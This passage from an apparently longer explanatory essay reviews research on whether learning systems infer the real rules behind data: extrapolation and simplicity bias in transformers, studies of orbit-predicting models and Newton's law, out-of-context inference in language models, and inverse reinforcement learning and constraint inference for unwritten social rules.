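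Nobody can compute this ideal, since no general method finds the shortest program. Program length also depends on the programming language, so a five-bit advantage in one language could disappear in another. Mészáros and colleagues do not prove that the shortest program for aⁿbⁿ would keep the numbers of a's and b's equal after a broken prompt. As evidence that real models share the preference for simplicity, they show that a transformer first learned to put a's before b's, which they consider the simpler rule, and later to match the numbers. That fits their theory, but a rule might be quick to learn for other reasons.

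A more serious objection is that the simplest rule may be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and agrees with it on all the training data. A learner biased toward short rules will learn the shortcut. One example is a rule for balanced brackets that works on every training string but rejects every longer string. The rule "asthma lowers the risk" is also short and fitted the pneumonia records.

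Researchers also disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, but the theorem it uses concerns predictions that improve as more data arrives from the true source, which doesn't help with prompts that source never produces. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they don't. In its experiments, a method that was much better at predicting the next bit was no better at extrapolating. On one benchmark, listing the programs that could have produced the data and weighting them equally gave the best extrapolation on average. Having the right program on the list mattered more there than favouring short programs.

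Transformers can sometimes learn a rule even where copying similar examples would give the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on a grid of cells that changes step by step according to XOR, a rule that gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. Gray removed one combination of inputs from everything the model had to predict. With three inputs, for example, the missing combination might be 111, which gives 1. Changing any single input gives 110, 101 or 011, which all give 0, so a method that copies the nearest examples must fail. A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing entry, and an analysis of its internals confirmed that it computed XOR exactly. The experiment doesn't establish how often such learning happens when models train on ordinary text.

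Another approach is to build in an assumption about unfamiliar prompts. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly alter the text before a model predicts the next word, for instance by inserting synonyms, both in training and in use. The model can then apply what it learned from familiar prompts to unfamiliar ones that are close to them. They report better predictions for text unlike the training data and similar performance on the rest. This approach makes sense when small changes in wording preserve the meaning. In Gray's task, though, every case close to the missing one has the opposite answer, and in aⁿbⁿ a single extra letter changes how many more are needed to complete the string.

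## A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing what kept it in its orbit. In the early 17th century he found that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of gravitation, which also explains other phenomena, such as the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

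The law of gravity differs from an unwritten rule in that planets can't break it, nobody enforces it, and it has no exceptions for emergencies. Every orbit in the data also depends on it, whereas the café log contains no visit where the owner's claim made a difference. In both cases, we can ask whether a learner that predicts well has found what generates the data. Orbits are a good test because researchers know the right answer exactly. The results can show whether a model may miss a law even when the data contains evidence for it, but not how often models miss social rules.

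### Near-perfect predictions

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every position at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that positions became discrete symbols like the words in a text. Then they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

The model predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately, with an R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet hadn't moved, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

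Under Newton's laws, a planet's future path depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in the system. Together these make up its *state*. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on the state when it learns something new about orbits. They test this with an *inductive bias probe*, which has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a *world model* to test for, meaning an account of the states and laws that produce the observations.
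2. They invent many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For orbits they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each using a different linear function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained model on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. They compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. Two inputs in similar states should get similar predictions from each copy, and two inputs in different states should usually get different ones.

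The probe measures which inputs the model treats as alike. It doesn't score individual predictions as right or wrong, because many functions fit the same 100 examples. The researchers compare the model with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The orbit model did poorly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

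### Five samples, five formulas

The researchers also tested one quantity from Newton's theory directly. The gravitational force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. They fine-tuned the model to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, while an oracle with the same number of labels predicted them well.

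Next they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in a much larger set of about 10,000 solar systems. They took five samples of 1,000 predictions and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit each sample.

| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Model, sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
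| Model, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Model, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Model, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Model, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when applied to the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which may be too strong a conclusion. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. If its predictions don't follow any short formula, the search could easily return a different bad fit each time. The predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas may not correspond to anything inside the model.

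The comparison with the oracle also has a weakness, because the oracle was given the planet's mass, m₁, and the transformer wasn't. The force is proportional to m₁, but the orbits contain almost no information about it. A heavier planet experiences a stronger force but needs proportionally more force to change its motion, so its mass barely affects its orbit when it is far lighter than its star, as the simulated planets were.

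This can explain only part of the failure. The researchers gave the model two true force values for each test system, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the formula they recovered, m₁/exp(r), was also wrong. In the solar system test, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter, but the predictions were still poor.

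### Positions that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues found a clearer pattern in two simpler settings. In one, a walker moves along a line of five positions. At each step it goes left, right or stays where it is, at random among the permitted moves. The model's only input is the list of moves.

| Position | Permitted next moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stay, right |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Left, stay, right |
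| 5 | Left, stay |

All three moves are equally likely from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a model could treat these positions as one state, "somewhere in the middle", without making its next prediction any worse. Vafa and colleagues call a grouping of states by their permitted next tokens a *next-token partition*. A model that has merged positions 2 and 4 will give the same answer for both when it is fine-tuned to say which end of the line is nearer.

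A model that treats positions 2 and 4 as the same will make worse predictions one step later. A walker who goes right from position 4 reaches the end of the line and can't go right again, but one who goes right from position 2 can. To predict every move well, the model has to keep track of the position. Other distinctions never affect any move. If the walker turns over a card on each visit to position 1, and nothing else depends on the card, keeping track of it would never improve a prediction. Likewise, distinguishing an owner's chair from a draughty one wouldn't improve predictions in the café's quiet hours.

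The other setting is Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs and flipping the ones they trap. The model again gets only the moves, so it would have to infer the board from them. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network. In Othello, the move each network rated most probable was legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time. On the line, that move was always legal, but this is a weak test because staying put is always allowed.

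In these settings the probe gives two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether the model gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and the second whether it gives different answers for different states. On the five-position line, an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, and a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to make legal moves had not helped the trained one.

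The models were worse at telling states apart when those states allowed the same next moves. The Othello transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when different boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they allowed different moves. All five types of network showed a gap in the same direction, both in Othello and on the line. Models fine-tuned to reconstruct the Othello board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

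Another result in the same paper suggests that the models encoded more information about the board than these scores reflect. The researchers fine-tuned them to identify which colour had more discs, a fact that doesn't determine the legal moves. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation for both findings. They traced which parts of the training signal had taught an Othello transformer about each square. Predicting the next move clearly helped the network learn the squares that affect which next moves are legal, but its contribution for the other squares was indistinguishable from zero. The network learned those squares in two indirect ways. First, later predictions use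 information that the network computed earlier in the game, as with the walker's position. Second, the network uses the same weights throughout the game, so learning to track a square when it matters also helps the network track it when it doesn't. The network therefore learns the less relevant squares too, but less reliably.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) try to correct this by training models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, which encourages the models to keep a consistent summary of the past. The paper reports better results than with ordinary training on tests of world modelling, reasoning and planning.

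However, better summaries can't supply a distinction that the records lack. In chess, a move may be missing from the records because it is illegal or because it is bad. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) points out that training on the next move alone doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. The café example has the same problem. One remedy in the paper is to train the model on all the legal moves in each position instead of the one played, but this requires someone who already knows the rules.

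*MetaOthello* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity between two versions of Othello. Some sequences of moves are legal in both versions but lead to different boards and different legal next moves. After such a sequence, the best prediction for a model trained on a mixture of the two games is a weighted combination of both sets of moves.

### Whether the test damaged the model

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a test that relies on it may destroy what it is meant to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it without changing the trained model, and fitted only a linear formula that predicts the force from the activity in one of the model's layers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full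 fine-tuning. A linear formula applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network must have done some useful computation.

Some trace of the force was to be expected in any good predictor of orbits. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a model that predicts the bend correctly has computed something closely related to the force, even if it did so by extending an ellipse.

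Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That is true of the data for the test on our own solar system, but the five strange formulas came from a model fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different stars, so the shared mass doesn't obviously explain them. The formula they recovered without fine-tuning is also only approximate. It contains the correct 1/r² term plus an extra term that depends on the distance and the star's mass.

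Vafa and colleagues had already given a reason not to rely on this kind of evidence. A linear readout can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Both findings could therefore be correct, since the orbit model may contain a good estimate of the force and still not use it when learning a new task. Similarly, a language model may contain the information that a car has to be at the car wash and still recommend walking.

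### From fitted ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the original model's design and changed three things about it.

The first problem was the bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The model that Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used its internal representation to plot a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds.

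The bins are also too wide to show much of the force. Each is about 0.014 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The last term in the formula above is how much a planet's path bends in a week. It is about 0.015 units for the Earth, roughly one bin, but nearly 900 times smaller than a bin for Neptune. A few weekly positions of Neptune therefore contain almost no sign of the force, so the model needs a much longer history.

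Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, but small errors then accumulated as the model predicted from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. Bansal and colleagues disturbed recorded driving for much the same reason. With well-chosen settings, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data Liu and colleagues tried.

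Even then, the model didn't compute forces precisely. The researchers tested for this with linear readouts like those Internò and colleagues used. When the model could see the last 100 positions, it behaved like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. The readouts recovered the ellipse's shape and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the model could see only the last two positions, it behaved like Newton, who explained orbits by forces, and the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

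Liu and colleagues consider their assumptions minimal, and none of the assumptions is about gravity. The model still had to learn from the data how the star's pull changes with distance. In that sense, the experiment shows that a transformer can learn a large part of the law of gravity.

But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. Newton's equations determine a planet's next position from its current position and velocity, and two successive positions are just enough to estimate both. With only these, the model can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, and the force is the only part of the calculation that isn't simple arithmetic. The researchers also had to know to look for force, which they list as a limitation.

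The model that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who didn't know Newton's laws and kept the best predictor would have chosen this ellipse-based model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would work better in situations unlike the training data, but they didn't test this. They also used the same gravitational pull for every star, so their results don't show whether the model could learn how force depends on mass.

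So the model could learn the law once someone had supplied the right assumption, but it remains unclear how a learner would find that assumption by itself. In the café, the equivalent might be telling the model that chairs can belong to people. The model could then consider the right explanation, but that wouldn't be enough, because the draught would still fit the quiet hours equally well. The orbit data, by contrast, does contain evidence about the force, and the short history made the model use it.

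Adding physics to a model doesn't always make it learn the force law. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained an orbit model to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as the next position. Its average squared error on later positions was 0.14, compared with 1.08 for the plain model, although the plain model's results varied greatly between training runs. In another experiment, they built the geometry of relative positions into a model. This reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.06 but made angular momentum drift more, so the model was less physically consistent by that measure.

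They also fine-tuned their models to predict forces from 25 labels per orbit. The plain model scored 0.34 for direction, where 1 means every predicted force points exactly the right way. The best of nine versions scored 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and an extra objective about how each body's representation changes over time.

### Working out the name of a city

Language models can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337", one of which was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. No example named Paris or was enough on its own to identify it.

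They then asked the model questions without showing it any of the distances. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a typical local food from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. The model had combined thousands of separate measurements with facts it had already learned about the world, without writing out any reasoning.

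But it didn't apply this knowledge everywhere. Its distance estimates were off by 283 km on average for cities as far away as those in training, and worse for nearby ones. A model that can identify a place as Paris should be able to estimate the distance to Brussels easily. The researchers suggest that it had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its training data.

The study includes four other tasks. In one, models learned simple functions from input-output pairs and could often write down the correct definition, though they struggled with more complicated functions. Another is closer to the orbit experiment. Each training example came from one of two unnamed functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and nothing in the data indicated that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when asked to pick the functions from a list, they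 did poorly, though better than chance.

In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The paper also designed its datasets so that almost every example was relevant to the hidden fact. In ordinary training data, the same clues would be scattered among unrelated documents.

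*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites studies of two related abilities. In later work by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked. Earlier work found evidence that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. Both abilities require the model to pick up a pattern across many training examples.

Prior knowledge probably accounts for much of the difference from the orbit model. Paris appeared many times in GPT-3.5's training data, so the model only had to work out which known city fitted the distances, whereas the orbit transformer had no earlier exposure to the idea of a force. But prior knowledge isn't always enough. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values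 were. Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three, but most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. They had only ten values in a prompt, whereas GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 training examples for each city.

Prior knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, which is larger and more famous, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, well-known cities in their main experiment. Similarly, a language model trained on a café's records might recognise a regular's favourite seat, because people write about those, but mistake a more unusual rule for the most similar familiar one.

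## Inferring a prohibition from what people avoid

The café and orbit models learned to predict what happens next. A learner can instead assume that people act to get what they want, and work backwards from their actions to their goals, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for a *policy*, a way of choosing actions, that earns a high total score. In the inverse problem, it receives recordings of someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

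People's behaviour is weaker evidence of their motives than it seems, which limits this approach. It still seems well suited to unwritten rules, because a model that knew why customers avoid the chair by the till could predict what they would do in a full room.

### Many motives for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every policy is then equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This eliminates the zero reward, but the true reward function needn't be the one with the widest margin.

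Other alternatives are harder to eliminate. Suppose a walker gains 5 points on entering a square and loses 5 on leaving it. On any walk that starts and ends outside the square, these points cancel out, so the best route stays the same. The general version, *potential shaping*, gives each place s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

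Here β is 1 if the walker cares equally about present and future rewards, and less than 1 if later rewards matter less. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method can tell the old reward from the new one using only an expert's behaviour, because both produce the same records. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the known results on this ambiguity to a wider class of problems. The expert's behaviour still cannot rule out any potential shaping, or any change to the rewards in situations the expert never visits, such as the full café. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the ambiguity may go beyond potential shaping when the expert also obeys safety constraints.

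Whether the ambiguity matters depends on which conditions change. Suppose commuters turn left at a fork because the left-hand street leads to a bridge. A reward function that gives points for turning left would predict their behaviour perfectly, but it would still predict a left turn after the bridge closed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model with a wrong starting assumption can likewise fit behaviour perfectly but have the wrong rewards, and so make wrong predictions about new conditions. But it also cites a 2021 result that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, so a learner doesn't always need to find the right one.

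### Customers who do the opposite of what they want

All of this assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, but they make systematic mistakes. A learner therefore has to infer both their motives and how they turn motives into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second a *planner*. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

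The customers who avoid the chair may respect the owner's claim and act sensibly. They may instead long to sit by the till but always do the opposite of what they want. Or they may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations fit the log equally well, though the second and third sound absurd. Watching the customers in more situations wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for a learner that can already predict every action perfectly. Whatever such a learner does on someone's behalf, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives it at least half the maximum possible loss.

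Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Any pair of planner and reward function determines the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The "fixed routine" explanation is little more than that description, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. Adding a minus sign to both the reward and the planner also turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, and barely makes it longer.

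Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the fixed routine, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by examples. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, as it does when extrapolating aⁿbⁿ.

People guess each other's motives all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. A machine would need similar assumptions, and the researchers hope a few will be enough.

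*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result about choices between two options. It allows for people who don't think carefully and fall back on a default:

log-odds of choosing A = attention × (value of A − value of B) + pull of the default

If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are about 1.4. With full attention (set to 1), they may value A more by 1.4 and have no default, or they may value B more by 1 and have a default that pulls them towards A by 2.4. More records of the same choices can't show which explanation is right. In the café, customers may prefer their usual seats or just walk to them out of habit.

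### Forbidding a route

*Constraint inference* assumes that the learner already knows roughly what people want, so it only has to infer what is forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives a method that ranks possible prohibitions by how well they explain the routes people take.

They assume that people usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones. Without prohibitions, the probability of a route with total reward R is proportional to e^R. A prohibition C removes some routes, and the rest become more probable in proportion. If nobody in the records broke C, the probability of N recorded routes is

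P(records | C) = (e^R₁ × e^R₂ × … × e^R_N) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the routes that C allows. If anybody broke C, the probability is zero. The top line is the same for every prohibition, so the best prohibition is the one that makes Z(C) smallest. In other words, it removes the routes that people would have been most likely to take but never did.

Suppose a model without prohibitions gives three routes across a park probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of 20 people, 12 take the second route, 8 take the third and nobody takes the first. If the first route is forbidden, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Each person's choice is then twice as probable, so the 20 choices together are 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable.

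Without some limit, the method would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Suppose 0.01 of the third route's probability of 0.2 belongs to a muddy shortcut, which none of the 20 people used. Once the first route is forbidden, the shortcut's probability rises to 0.02. Forbidding the shortcut too makes the records about 1.5 times as probable, even though there was a two-in-three chance that nobody would use it if it were allowed.

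Scobee and Sastry therefore add prohibitions one at a time:

1. They calculate how often each place, action or other feature would appear in people's routes under the prohibitions found so far.
2. From those that appear in no recorded route, they choose the one that should have appeared most often.
3. They add it if it brings the predicted routes closer to the recorded ones by more than a set threshold, and otherwise stop.

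If people would otherwise have done the forbidden thing with probability p, the improvement in the last step is −ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 for the first route and 0.02 for the muddy shortcut. With the researchers' preferred threshold of 0.1, the method adds the first prohibition and rejects the second.

The improvement doesn't depend on the number of people. At this threshold, the method only finds rules against things that people would otherwise do at least 9.5% of the time. It would miss a rule against something that 5% of people would otherwise do, even if all of 10,000 people avoided it, which would be overwhelming evidence of a rule. In a simulated grid with 100 recorded routes, the method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have moved that way.

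If even one person breaks a rule, for example in an emergency, the method can't infer that rule, however many others kept it. Scobee and Sastry list this limitation as something they want to improve.

### A prohibition that doesn't exist

The factor of a million depends on the assumption that half the people would have taken the first route if they could. Suppose the model's data show that this route is the shortest but not that it passes a pig farm. Because of the farm, only 2% of people would take the route even without a rule. The chance that 20 people would all avoid it is then about 67%, so the evidence for a prohibition is a factor of about 1.5. The model calculates correctly from a wrong estimate of what people would do without a rule, which can also happen with the empty chair.

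More data can make this worse for a while. After 40 people, the model's factor is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and there is still a 45% chance that nobody has walked past the farm. Eventually somebody will, and the model will stop inferring a prohibition, but this could take a very long time if only one person in 100,000 can stand the smell. Meanwhile, a delivery robot that relied on the model would not use the route even if the other two were closed.

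Scobee and Sastry reduced this risk in a test with people. They first recorded people crossing an empty space to learn what kinds of path people prefer. They then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The method found the obstacle in the middle, though not its full extent, and also marked three empty patches of floor as forbidden. The recordings of the empty space serve the same purpose as the second café, where nobody owns the chair by the till, but researchers can rarely remove a social rule to see what people do without it.

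Newer methods also depend on knowing what people would otherwise do. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) first trains a network to predict how a robot moves, then uses it to generate routes that are close to the expert's but would earn more reward. If the expert could have taken one of these routes and didn't, the method treats this as evidence that something forbids it. In simulations of robots, it identified prohibitions more accurately than earlier methods that work from existing recordings, and it needed no recordings of violations. But the main version requires a known reward function. If the expert took a longer route for the view, and the reward function doesn't include views, the method would treat that choice as evidence of a rule that doesn't exist.

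Comparing people with different preferences can help reveal a prohibition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups people by their preferences while searching for prohibitions that apply to all of them. If people who like short routes and people who like quiet ones both avoid the same path, a shared rule becomes more plausible. This wouldn't help with the farm, because nobody likes the smell of pigs, so every group would avoid it even without a rule.

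Another option is to ask for better evidence. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates several possible prohibitions that fit the existing demonstrations and uses them to obtain new demonstrations that should be more informative. For the café, this would mean asking for a log of a crowded morning.

A learner could also treat a prohibition as a very large penalty and infer it as part of the reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this simpler approach and finds a trade-off between simplicity and how well the result carries over to new environments. In the café, a dislike of the draught works like a penalty, but customers would not break a strict rule however much they stood to gain.

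### Trees and the space around them

Even with perfect data on safe behaviour, the prohibition a learner finds may be too broad. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expert driving through a forest without hitting the trees. The real rule is "don't hit a tree", but the expert also never gets so close to a tree, at such a speed, that a crash is unavoidable. An expert who avoids only the trees drives in exactly the same way as one who also avoids those situations, so safe driving can't show which rule the expert is following. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a standard method learns the broader rule.

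The size of the forbidden area a learner infers depends on the vehicle it watches. Suppose a lorry needs 20 metres to stop and a small car needs 5. A learner that watches the lorry will conclude that driving at full speed within 20 metres of a tree is forbidden. If it then controls the small car, it will be needlessly cautious. Learning from the small car and then driving the lorry is safer, since the lorry's planner can allow for the longer stopping distance.

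Qadri and colleagues tested this by simulating a nimble vehicle and a clumsy one, each with about 200 demonstrations of driving around a circular obstacle. The learned forbidden areas roughly matched the theory, and the clumsy vehicle's was larger. They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the area forbidden for all of them, but they haven't tested this remedy.

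People's habits can hide a rule in a similar way. Someone who has promised not to drink may stay out of pubs altogether. An observer might conclude that the promise was about pubs, and be surprised when the same person drinks only lemonade at a wedding.

### Learning the rules of an apple orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, applied this kind of reasoning to a simulated community of agents that collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river gets polluted, so somebody has to clean it. Each agent has its own land and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

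A newcomer watches three experienced agents for 300 steps and tries to work out their rules. It considers 68 candidate rules, 31 prohibitions and 37 duties. Some are sensible, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land" and "cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted". Others are pointless, such as "don't move when you are facing north". The experienced agents follow five of the 68.

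The newcomer assumes that everybody else knows the rules and mostly keeps them while pursuing their own interests. After each action, it updates its belief in every candidate rule v:

new belief in v ∝ P(action | v) × old belief in v

The probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, minus any penalties for breaking v. The newcomer starts with a 5% belief in each rule and adopts a rule when that belief reaches 95%. The evidence must favour the rule by a factor of 361 to raise its odds from 1:19 to 19:1.

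Suppose an agent has five equally good moves and a rule attaches a penalty of 1 to one of them. The probability of each permitted move is about 0.229, compared with 0.2 without the rule, a ratio of 1.145. About 44 permitted moves are enough to raise the probability that the rule exists to 95%. One violation offsets the evidence from about six permitted moves, so a learner can still infer a rule that is occasionally broken, which Scobee and Sastry's method doesn't allow.

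Over 13 runs, the newcomer learned most of the real rules within 300 steps. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps. *Recall*, the share of real rules that the newcomer adopted, reached 0.83, but *precision*, the share of adopted rules that were real, was only 0.32.

| Steps watched | Real rules adopted (of 5) | Precision | False rules adopted (estimated) |
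|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 2.9 | 0.43 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 4.0 | 0.34 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 0.32 | 8.8 |

The estimates in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from average precision and recall. They suggest that the newcomer ended up with about 13 rules, nine of them false. When the experienced agents followed only one real rule, the newcomer still adopted about nine false ones. Longer observation helped it find real rules, but it adopted false ones faster.

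### Why the newcomer wouldn't move near a dirty river

One false rule the newcomer inferred was "don't move when the river is more than 55% polluted". The experienced agents had no such rule. They cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely got that dirty, and the newcomer concluded that they were avoiding something forbidden.

If the river never got that dirty, the newcomer never saw whether the others would stand still. Its belief in the false rule still rose from 5%, probably because the method assumes that agents plan ahead. An agent that would have to stop moving beside a dirty river has a good reason to clean it, so every cleaning counts as some evidence for the false rule. The real explanation was a duty to clean, but the method evaluates each rule as if it were the only one, so the duty didn't weaken that evidence.

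Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute another group of errors to the same shortcut. If cleaners must act when pollution exceeds 30%, they will also act when it exceeds 40%, so the newcomer may adopt both rules. The 40% rule isn't one of the five, but it follows from one of them and does no harm. The precision of 0.32 therefore exaggerates the problem, though the paper doesn't report how many of the false rules were harmless in this way.

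The rule about the dirty river could cause harm. If the cleaner left and pollution rose above 55%, a newcomer that believed the rule would stop moving when somebody needed to go and clean. As with the pneumonia model, the error would stay hidden as long as others kept doing the work that made the rule look true.

### The farmer who couldn't catch the cleaner

The newcomer also missed a real rule, which was that farmers had to pay cleaners in apples. Paying meant chasing a cleaner around the grid, and farmers often failed. The newcomer saw farmers who didn't pay and often inferred that they had no duty to, so its belief in the duty averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps.

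Someone who sees a neighbour run for a bus and miss it doesn't usually conclude that the neighbour wanted to stay at home. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a better learner would likewise distinguish failing to fulfil a duty from not having one. To do that, it needs to account for how hard the duty is to fulfil, as well as what people want.

Duties were also harder to pass on. In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the duties tended to die out even when agents lived for 600 steps. Everyone demonstrates a prohibition all the time, but only cleaners demonstrate the duty to clean, and only when the river is dirty. The agents in this experiment also chose which rules to follow again every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through.

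### Missing a rule and inventing one

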